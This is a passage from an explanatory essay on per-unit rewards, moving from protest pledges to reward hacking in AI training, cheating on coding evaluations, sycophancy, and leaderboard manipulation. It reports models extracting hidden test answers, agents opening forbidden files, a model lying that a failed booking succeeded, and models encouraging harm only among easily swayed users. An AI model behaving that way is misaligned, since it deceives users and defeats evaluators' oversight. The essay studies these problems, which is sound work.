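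The finding suggests that a small penalty can be worse than none if people were behaving well for other reasons. It does not prove that fines in general backfire, as is often claimed, because it comes from a small number of centres in one city and the fine was low. Parents would surely hurry if being ten minutes late cost them a day's wages.

### Pledges per protester

Some campaigners try to deter a protest by making it raise money for a cause the protesters oppose. Planned Parenthood, which runs abortion clinics in the United States, has invited supporters to pledge a sum for each protester outside a clinic. In 2014, people in the German town of Wunsiedel pledged money for every metre that neo-Nazis marched through the town, and the money went to an organisation that helps people leave the far right.

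The cause's own supporters can produce the units that donors pay for, whether protesters or metres. A supporter who wants the clinic to get another $10 can stand with the protesters for an hour. If 100 supporters join 200 real opponents, donors pay for 300 people, and the crowd looks 50% larger even though the scheme was meant to shrink it. The organiser could try to count only sincere opponents, but there's no easy way to identify them.

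Supporters can also remove the deterrent entirely. Most donors will want a limit on what they owe, so suppose they agree to pay for no more than 300 people. If supporters will fill any gap, the clinic gets $3,000 whether or not a particular opponent comes, so the pledge gives him no reason to stay away. In this case, p and r in the net penalty both equal 1. A fixed donation announced in advance would raise the same amount and would also give him no reason to stay away.

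There is very little evidence on whether pledges deter anyone. The neo-Nazis in Wunsiedel completed their march, and the pledge's organisers celebrated the money it had raised. No study seems to have compared turnout at similar protests with and without a pledge. Such a study would be hard to do well, because campaigners tend to organise pledges against the protests they expect to be largest. Some protesters may enjoy the extra attention. The organisers' aims are also mixed, since a pledge that kept every protester at home would raise nothing.

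## What does a learning system do when its reward is paid per unit?

Hanoi's rat farmers and the managers of China's refrigerant factories found easier ways to get paid than their payers intended. A computer program can also find an easier way to earn reward, without understanding what its designers wanted, if they reward it for each countable sign of success.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by trial and error. The program takes an action, the training software returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99 one step later and about 0.37 a hundred steps later. To train a language model this way, developers have it write several answers to the same question, score each one, and adjust the model to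 write more answers like the best ones. The scores can come from a program that tests the model's code, another model that acts as a judge, or users' ratings.

*Reward hacking* occurs when a learning system raises its measured reward in ways that don't serve the designer's goal. The designer gives the reward, the system is the recipient, and the unit is whatever earns the reward. This can happen without anyone intending it, because if the system produces easy units by chance during training, the algorithm makes them more common.

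### A reward for each step

Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a charging station and gives it a reward of 10 for arriving. The robot will rarely get there by chance, so she adds a reward of 1 for each step towards the station and 0 for each step away. A robot that steps forward and back forever then earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. At a discount of 0.99, this is worth

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.

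A robot that starts five steps away and walks straight to the station earns about 14.5, including the 10 for arriving. Even from one step away, going in earns 11 while stepping back and forth is worth almost 50, so the robot does best under this reward by never arriving.

The designer could raise the reward for arriving to 50, which is just enough. But the loop is worth more when the system gives more weight to future rewards. At a discount factor of 0.999 it is worth about 500, so the reward for arriving would have to be ten times as large.

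In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a learning system to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer and at first did not penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards a designer can safely add. Their method gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which the designer would normally make higher for situations closer to the goal. A move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

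γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount. Over a route of n moves that starts at s₀ and ends at sₙ, these extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. On an endless route, the term for the last situation shrinks to nothing, as long as the potentials stay within bounds. On a route that ends at the goal, it is zero if the designer sets the goal's potential to zero. So every route from the same starting point earns the same extra total, −Φ(s₀).

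Suppose the robot starts three steps from the station, and its potential is minus the number of steps left. Its first step forward earns 1.02, and a step back from there loses 0.97. Going back and forth forever earns 3 in total. Walking straight to the station also earns 3, plus the reward for arriving, which is worth 9.8 by then, so looping is no longer the better choice.

The theorem guarantees that such extra rewards never change which behaviour is best, even if the potential is badly chosen. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any extra reward without this form will change the best behaviour for the worse in some environment. The guarantee doesn't cover what a system learns in a limited amount of training, and a badly chosen potential can slow learning.

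The method also doesn't correct a wrong goal. If the original reward is for each dead rat, breeding rats is still the best behaviour after the designer adds a potential. To apply the idea to rats, a city would have to pay for every fall in the total number and charge for every rise, so that a farmer who bred 500 rats and killed them all would end up with nothing. Hanoi couldn't have done this, because it would have had to count every live rat, including those on the farms, and it could count only tails.

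### Points for each item on a medical checklist

Many questions have no answer that a program can check. Developers often write a *rubric* for them, a checklist of criteria, and have another model judge each answer against it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) investigated the most common way of turning these verdicts into a reward, which is to add them up:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights).

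Here s is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets a criterion and 0 if not, and w is the criterion's weight, which is negative for things an answer should avoid. The software clips the result to the range 0 to 1.

This formula gives a fixed reward for each criterion, however hard it is to satisfy. Suppose a rubric has 30 criteria of equal weight, and one of them is to tell the patient to call an ambulance. An answer that leaves this out loses a thirtieth of the reward, but it more than makes up the loss if it satisfies two other criteria by reminding the patient to rest and to drink water. A small model can't reliably identify which patients need an ambulance, but it can already remind people to drink water. The expected reward is found by multiplying the chance of satisfying each criterion by that criterion's share of the total weight, then adding the results. The easiest way to raise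 this sum is to satisfy more of the simple criteria.

The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions with this reward. They then measured *coverage*, the models' score on checklists written for each question in HealthBench, a public test of health conversations. They also measured *appropriateness*, the models' score on criteria that practising doctors had written, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. These criteria were not used in training. In the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In the larger one, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

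After training, the smaller model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model's 10,890-character reply met neither of the doctors' two criteria for the case. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, and recommending a needless, high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Both of these effects were smaller than the 1.1-point change from rewording an answer without changing its meaning. A designer could run this check on a reward before paying for training.

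### What went wrong with the checklist?

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time. The table gives their results for the smaller model.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
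| Sum, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with a strong penalty for departing from the untrained model | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| Sum, plus a criterion on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| Rewritten groups, plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

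Tripling the weight of the critical criteria didn't help. Penalizing departures from the untrained model restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the model from learning much, as the low coverage shows.

The researchers also conclude that length was not the cause, since answers 42 per cent shorter were hardly more appropriate. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, which weakens this evidence. A better comparison is the model whose judge read the same checklist but gave a single overall mark. Its answers were nearly as long as those of the model trained on the sum, but scored almost 11 points higher.

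Grouping the criteria makes cheap points harder to collect. A group counts only if the answer satisfies every criterion in it, so a reminder to drink water earns nothing when the answer fails the rest of its group. If the model satisfies each criterion independently of the others, improving its chance on one of them pays

(the group's share of the total weight) × (the chance that the rest of the group holds).

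Grouping the checklist items without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the model had lost. The researchers' own method, ProRubric, recovered 10.8 points. It uses a language model to rewrite each checklist as two to five groups and add to each group a condition under which that group fails, such as delaying urgent care.

Even so, the model remained 17 points below where it had started. The rewards for the groups still add up, so a model can make up for failing one group by satisfying another, and adding material still raises its reward. All-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem essential, because a version that gave partial credit for each group did about as well as ProRubric.

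Mahmoud and colleagues, who had reported a similar reversal earlier in 2026, blamed rubrics that leave out important failings. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the cause is summing the criterion scores, but its results support both explanations. One extra criterion rewarded the model for answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the person asking. It recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping did, even though the reward was still a sum. But the criterion had as much weight as a whole group and covered nearly the same things as the doctors' criteria, so some improvement was to be expected.

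The most appropriate answers came from a model that received no reward per criterion. It was trained to imitate published answers, each the highest-scoring of six on a rubric. It scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and about matched ProRubric on coverage. A rubric can apparently be useful for choosing among finished answers even when it is harmful as a reward that a model optimizes over hundreds of rounds of training. The comparison may be unfair, however, if a stronger model wrote the published answers. Imitation also lowered the larger model's score on a test of graduate-level science by 12 points.

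Language models did all of this scoring. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with doctors' verdicts almost as well as the average doctor did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). But while it measured a 28-point fall in appropriateness, a judge from the same model family as the one that supplied the training rewards measured a fall of 8 points, and a third judge measured 19. The fall is therefore well supported, but its size is much less certain. The trained models were also far smaller than those most people use, and a more capable model might satisfy the important criteria as easily as the trivial ones.

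The effect also varied by subject. On a separate test that scored appropriateness by the same four criteria in every subject, the sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in everyday dialogue, but raised them by 16 points in writing. Naming an item earned about a third as much as adding real but unrequested content in medicine, but almost nothing in writing. This fits the idea that a per-unit reward does most harm where units are easy to produce, although the researchers say they can't fully explain why writing improved.

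### Seventy-two simulated rule systems

Laws and regulations reward people for meeting stated conditions, so a model trained to maximize its reward under them might learn to satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested this with SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations as they stood before authorities amended them to close loopholes. Another 20 contained loopholes that the researchers had planted, and the last 20 moved those planted loopholes into invented worlds.

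In each system, a language model reads the rules and a list of what earns points, then writes a plan. It is never told to look for loopholes. A second model simulates the plan, working out which actions it involves, what they lead to and how many points they earn. Training then makes high-scoring plans more likely. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the software adds a rule against it, and the next round begins.

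In the 32 historical systems, the trained model found 61.25 per cent of the loopholes that real authorities had later closed, after ten rounds of six plans each. The same model found 53.75 per cent when it wrote 60 plans without training, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. Training had no clear advantage in the systems with planted loopholes. The trained model found about 52 per cent of them in both the realistic and the invented settings, while the untrained model, with 60 attempts, found 44 per cent in the realistic settings and 61 per cent in the invented ones.

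These results suggest that the model already had much of the ability, and that asking for a high score was enough to elicit it. The model may have read about some of the historical loopholes, which were public, but remembering them can't explain its success in the invented worlds, where the researchers had replaced every familiar institution.

Liu and colleagues built the planted loopholes from a list of ten types. One is the "accounting loophole", in which an institution turns performance into countable units and people manipulate the count. For example, agencies judged by caseload split cases or file duplicates. Two other types cover other easy ways to get units. People either manufacture units by creating problems they are then rewarded for solving, or relabel them by manipulating the labels that decide who qualifies for a payment. The paper reports results only for each set of systems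 as a whole, so we can't tell whether models find loopholes in countable units more easily than other loopholes.

Larger penalties did little to prevent the behaviour. When the researchers multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found most of the same loopholes. A likely reason is that many of the plans broke no rule and so incurred no penalty.

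New rules helped only partly. In five systems run for 100 rounds, the model went on finding loopholes after its best scores had stopped rising. Some later plans kept the old trick and changed the wording to suit the new rule. When asked to check its own plans, the model flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes.

The main weakness of the study is that a language model also ran the simulated society. Human reviewers found its translation of plans into actions reasonable in about 90 per cent of their judgements. The same model decided which plans matched a historical loophole, and it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 cases. Neither check shows that the consequences it calculated resemble those in a real tax office or hospital.

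The trained model could also have learned which plans the simulator tends to score highly instead of how to exploit the rules. To test this, the researchers asked the model which of two plans would score higher, and it was right only 53.7 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. This is some evidence against that explanation, but training could still have taught the model a pattern that it can't identify when asked. Liu and colleagues treat their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world damage.

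### How cheating changes a measurement

The most capable commercial models also find ways to pass tests without doing the work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

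METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts an attempt to score better as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. In some cases, the model extracted information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

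| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three methods solves the problem. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underestimate a model that could have done some of the tasks honestly. If it counts cheating as success, it credits the model with work it never did. When METR left the attempts out, it had no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a model's limits. METR considers none of the estimates robust. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of rival models.

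METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. The published findings were still unflattering to OpenAI. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI also admits to "instances of the model cheating on tasks" in its own documentation.

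### How often do current agents cheat?

In September 2026, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a broader comparison, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *CheatBench* gave nine AI agents difficult assignments in ten categories and, in most of them, planted a clue to a dishonest shortcut. In one task, the agent had to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata pointed to a file with the coordinates. An agent that noticed the clue was counted as cheating only if it tried to read or use the file.

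The overall rates ranged from 11.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 47 per cent. These are averages over the ten categories. Unlike the other nine, one category measures how far an agent shifts a probability estimate towards the user's opinion.

An agent's overall cheating rate is a poor guide to what it will do in a new setting, because the rate can differ greatly between categories and with the software around the model. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2 per cent of board games but in every professional assignment, where the shortcut was a competitor's finished work. Across the nine categories that involve using tools, Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6 per cent with its developer's own software and 96.6 per cent with a general-purpose alternative.

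Telling agents to submit their own work or not to cheat often reduced cheating substantially but did not eliminate it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher after the reminder to do its own work. In one protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs, then opened the file in its next command. Such cases are hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the task. Others are more debatable, because CheatBench often doesn't state the ban on outside help, and an agent may assume it can use any file in its workspace. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply after the researchers changed one sentence in the instructions so that the agent had to show its ability against other players instead of beating the best chess programs.

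On matched tasks in CheatBench, two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the planted clues than newer models and were less likely to use the ones they found. Better file exploration could explain why the newer models found more clues, but not why they were more likely to use them once found. The difference is consistent with heavier reinforcement learning in the newer models, but CheatBench can't show that training rewards caused the cheating. It tests finished agents without comparing them with versions trained differently, the models differ in many other ways, and the comparison covers only 69 tasks.

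Developers may be able to reduce this behaviour substantially. Across the nine tool-use categories, Claude Opus 5 cheated 48.8 per cent of the time on average, while its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged about 11 per cent. But Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, so METR took some comfort from the fact that people had noticed. If a later model shows much less misbehaviour, it may have become more honest, or training may have taught it to avoid detection. METR says outsiders can't tell which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

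## What happens when users can trigger the metrics that steer or price a deployed AI system?

Developers and researchers wrote the checklists and tests in the last section. Once a company releases a model, much of what it counts comes from users, who click a thumbs-up, vote for one of two answers or stop typing. A *user-triggered metric* is a number that a user can change by their own actions. A company can use such numbers to train a model, rank it against rivals or calculate a bill. The risks depend on who produces the units and who gains from them.

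| Use | Unit | Who produces it | Cost of producing one | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A thumbs-up | Any user | A click | Usually nobody directly, but the model learns to repeat what earned it |
| Ranking | A vote for one of two answers | Any visitor to the site | A question and a click | The winning model's developer |
| Billing per resolved query | A customer who asks for no more help | The customer | Nothing | The vendor |
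| Billing per token | A fragment of text | The provider, which also reports the count | Very little, if the provider only reports it | The provider |

### How a thumbs-up becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models with reinforcement learning. The company scores each answer with several reward signals, which reflect whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weights given to these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

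Users rate answers the model has already given, so their ratings can't directly score the new answers it writes in training. A developer can train a second model to predict how users would rate the new answers. Some methods skip this step and train the model directly on old conversations, teaching it to follow answers that got a thumbs-up and avoid those that got a thumbs-down.

Adding user ratings to a model's reward weakens the influence of the other signals, even if those signals stay the same. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and a flattering one 0.6, but their predicted user ratings are 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer scores higher overall once w exceeds one-third. The model then learns to flatter, even though the candid answer still scores higher for quality.

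### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

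The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

This explanation fits the arithmetic above, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI did not publish the weights, or the results of training the same model without the thumbs ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery those ratings caused.

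According to OpenAI, the update generally did well in its standard tests, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update largely because of their response.

That trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had just become a reward. Flattery that earns approval in training will also earn it in the trial. Officials in Hanoi would have made the same mistake if they had judged the bounty's success by the number of tails handed in.

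The users presumably liked the answers they rated highly, so they weren't cheating as the rat farmers were. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. If a user enjoys hearing that she should quit her job, her click records that enjoyment but not any regret she may feel a month later.

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is closer to the goal but harder to measure, since someone who keeps coming back may be either satisfied or dependent. Its commitment to block a launch over problems such as deception, even when user trials look good, seems more useful because it lets a tester's judgement overrule the trial results.

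### Models that learned whom to manipulate

A few months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on user feedback could produce behavior much worse than flattery. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on those with especially good or bad ratings, then let it talk to the simulated users again.

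They chose four settings in which some users might reward bad behaviour. When users talked about their problems as if to a therapist and seemed to want encouragement to use drugs, steal or be violent, the model learned to give it. When they asked about politics, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views. When they were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.

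In the fourth setting, a user wanted to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. The model tended to get a bad rating when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea.

At first, every simulated user was open to this kind of influence. Most people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2 per cent would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from clues in their background. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

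A model that can tell users apart can gain approval by giving harmful encouragement to a small group of easily swayed users, because it can still give everyone else good advice. Suppose good advice gets a thumbs-up from 80 per cent of ordinary users and half of the easily swayed ones, while harmful encouragement gets one from all of the easily swayed users and none of the others. If 2 per cent of users are easily swayed, giving everyone good advice gets approval 79.4 per cent of the time, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets it 2 per cent of the time. Giving harmful encouragement only to the easily swayed users, and good advice to the rest, raises approval to 80.4 per cent.

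The gain is small, but nothing in the reward opposes it. If the model is unsure about a particular user, encouragement pays once the chance that she is easily swayed exceeds

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 62 per cent.

The 2 per cent doesn't appear in this calculation. What matters is how confidently the model can identify the person it is talking to.

This kind of targeting is also hard to detect. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores often barely changed. When 2 per cent of the users in training were easily swayed, the model scored no differently from the original.

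Their safeguards had mixed results. They added ordinary safety examples to the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This made the therapy model look better on the tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement. They also had another model discard harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings, which customers would soon have discovered, and instead learned to steer people away from booking, which is much harder to notice.

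The main limitation is that no real person took part. The researchers gave the model background text describing each simulated user as gullible or independent, although they report that the effect persisted when they didn't say so outright. They admit that the setting about risky choices was unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. The experiments are good evidence that a model trained on ratings can learn to find and exploit easily swayed users, but they can't show how many such users there are or how clearly a model could recognise them.

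Some users may also give misleading ratings on purpose, which Williams and colleagues list among the reasons feedback can be unreliable. Their results suggest why a small group might be enough to affect a model's behaviour. If the model learns to treat different kinds of people differently, a few users' ratings can change how it behaves towards people like them while barely changing its average behaviour.

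### How votes become a ranking

Ratings that rank models attract more deliberate manipulation, because someone profits from a higher rank. The best-known ranking is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names.

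Arena was valued at $3.1 billion after a funding round in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Individuals use the site for free, and the company sells developers and other firms detailed analyses based on its users' feedback. It therefore has a strong interest in keeping the ranking credible, but some of the companies it ranks are also potential customers.

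Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ),

where a and b are their strengths. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes at once, so a win against a strong model counts for more than a win against a weak one. Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like the one for chess ratings. On that scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win 64 per cent of their contests, ignoring ties. A lead of 10 points corresponds to about 51 per cent, which few users would notice, but several models may fit into a gap of that size.

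The calculation links every model's score to every other's, so if voters start to prefer B to C, the scores of models that have been compared with B or C also change. This makes good use of limited data, but a vote can then affect the rank of a model that wasn't in the comparison.

### How easily could someone rig the votes?

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change a model's place near the top if the site had no defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds of votes were enough to improve a model's rank. Both used simulations with past votes (about 1.7 million in the vote-rigging experiments), so neither interfered with the live ranking.

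Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found that someone could raise a favoured model's position by voting dishonestly, choosing questions that suit it, or entering other models whose presence improves its rank. In their tests on more than 100,000 public votes covering 55 models, each approach could lift a model by as many as 15 to 20 places, and a combination could lift one by 45.

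The largest gains are less alarming than they sound, because the manipulator could add up to 10,000 votes in the voting and question-choosing tests, a tenth of the dataset. Adding the same share on a site with millions of votes would take far more work. But small improvements needed less than 2 per cent of the votes, and moving up one or two places can matter a great deal at the top of a ranking.

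The operator has taken the threat seriously. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes the weakness, which the researchers disclosed to the operator in August 2024. They also worked with the operator on defences. The site already limited how fast people could vote and looked for bots and malicious users, and it was adding logins and tests to tell people from machines. These measures make votes harder to cast, which is the right approach when honest and dishonest votes look the same. The operator said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking, which is only partly reassuring because it would know only about attempts it had detected.

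The top of a ranking can also change without manipulation. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM searched for the votes that mattered most. Removing two of 57,477 votes reversed the order of the top two models. In both votes, the leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th, and another language model rated the voters' choices as unusual.

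The leaders were two versions of GPT-4 with almost equal scores, and the researchers picked the two votes after seeing all the results, so this doesn't mean that two dishonest votes could take a mediocre model to the top. The order of the top two carried almost no information, although a developer could still have advertised first place. The ranking on MT-bench, a smaller test with 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was much more robust. The researchers had to remove 92 of its 3,355 judgements to change the leader.

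### Testing 27 versions before a launch

A developer can also gain from honest votes by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 unnamed versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and that Google tested ten between January and March. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

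Part of the advantage is luck. Each score contains random error because the number of votes is limited, and the highest of several scores is likely to have been raised by that error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest score among ten identical models will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, and the highest among 27 will be about 2 standard errors too high.

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The operator, LMArena, disputed the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped and attributing the difference to ordinary noise.

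Both sides are right about this experiment. Given the published intervals, a gap of 17 points or more would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The researchers agreed that the gap was noise, since they had deliberately entered identical models. They argued that a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from that noise. From the same intervals, one can estimate that the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high.

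The size of the advantage in practice is much less certain. The study simulated it with models of varying quality, but reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. They can't both be right for the same simulation, because testing more versions can't lower the expected top score. Arena objected more basically that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would fade as new users voted on the released model.

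Fresh votes remove luck, but developers still gain an advantage by choosing a version that voters really prefer. Arena's operator doesn't think this is a problem. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that if testing helps developers satisfy millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". The researchers worry that developers will learn to please Arena's voters without making better models.

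The Llama 4 incident supports the researchers' concern. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta entered an "experimental" version that came second in the ranking. Users who tried the public release found that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style seen in the contests. The operator later disclosed that Meta had tuned the experimental version to appeal to voters. The votes may all have been sincere, but the model they were cast for wasn't available to the public.

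Entering more versions also gives a developer more of the site's questions to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. They trained a model on different amounts of Arena data and measured how often it won on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions in the same style. Its win rate rose from 23.5 per cent with no Arena data to 49.9 per cent when Arena data made up 70 per cent of the training data. The model improved little on other tasks.

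Arena objected that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result is not evidence about human votes. The researchers note that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's. But a correlation among models that weren't trained for a test may not hold for one that was. The experiment shows that a developer can improve a model on Arena's kind of question without improving it much elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much real voters would reward that improvement.

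Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models and had complained about how rarely they appeared in contests. The researchers recommended that the site publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. The operator's policy, published in September (LMArena, 2025), still lets developers test several unreleased versions and withdraw them. But the site lists only models that the public can use, and marks a score from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

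This rule deals well with lucky scores and with developers that test one model and release another, but a developer can still choose the version that best suits Arena's voters. Showing that this version is also better at ordinary work would require measuring its performance on that work.

### Does a silent customer count as a satisfied one?

Some companies now charge for customer-service software by the problem solved. Intercom sells an AI agent called Fin, which answers customers' questions on behalf of other businesses. Each business pays $0.99 per "outcome", on top of a monthly plan. The usual outcome is a resolution, which can be confirmed or assumed. A resolution is confirmed when the customer indicates that the answer helped, for instance by typing "Ok thanks". It is assumed when the customer asks for no more help within 24 hours of Fin's last answer.

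Under the rules, the business pays when a customer goes silent, even if he leaves frustrated by the answer. It doesn't pay if Fin detects the frustration and passes him to a person, or if he asks for one.

Counting silence as success is reasonable, because many people who get what they need close the window without saying so. If Intercom could charge only for confirmed answers, it would go unpaid for much of its work and have a reason to pester customers for confirmation. But a silent customer may also have given up, telephoned instead or gone to a competitor.

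The real price of a solved problem therefore depends on how many of the silent customers Fin helped. Suppose that out of 1,000 customers, 300 confirm that Fin helped, 400 go silent and 300 ask for more help. Leaving aside the monthly plan, the business pays for 700 resolutions, or $693. Each solved problem cost $1.16 if Fin solved three-quarters of the silent customers' problems, but $1.73 if it solved only a quarter. The business could estimate the actual share by contacting a random sample of the silent customers, if enough of them reply.

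Intercom's rules sensibly limit the business to one charge per conversation, however many questions the customer asks, so Intercom can't earn more by splitting one conversation into several resolutions. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge, even in a later billing period. The rules don't guarantee a cancellation if he starts a new conversation, so one unsolved problem could produce two charges if he gives up both times.

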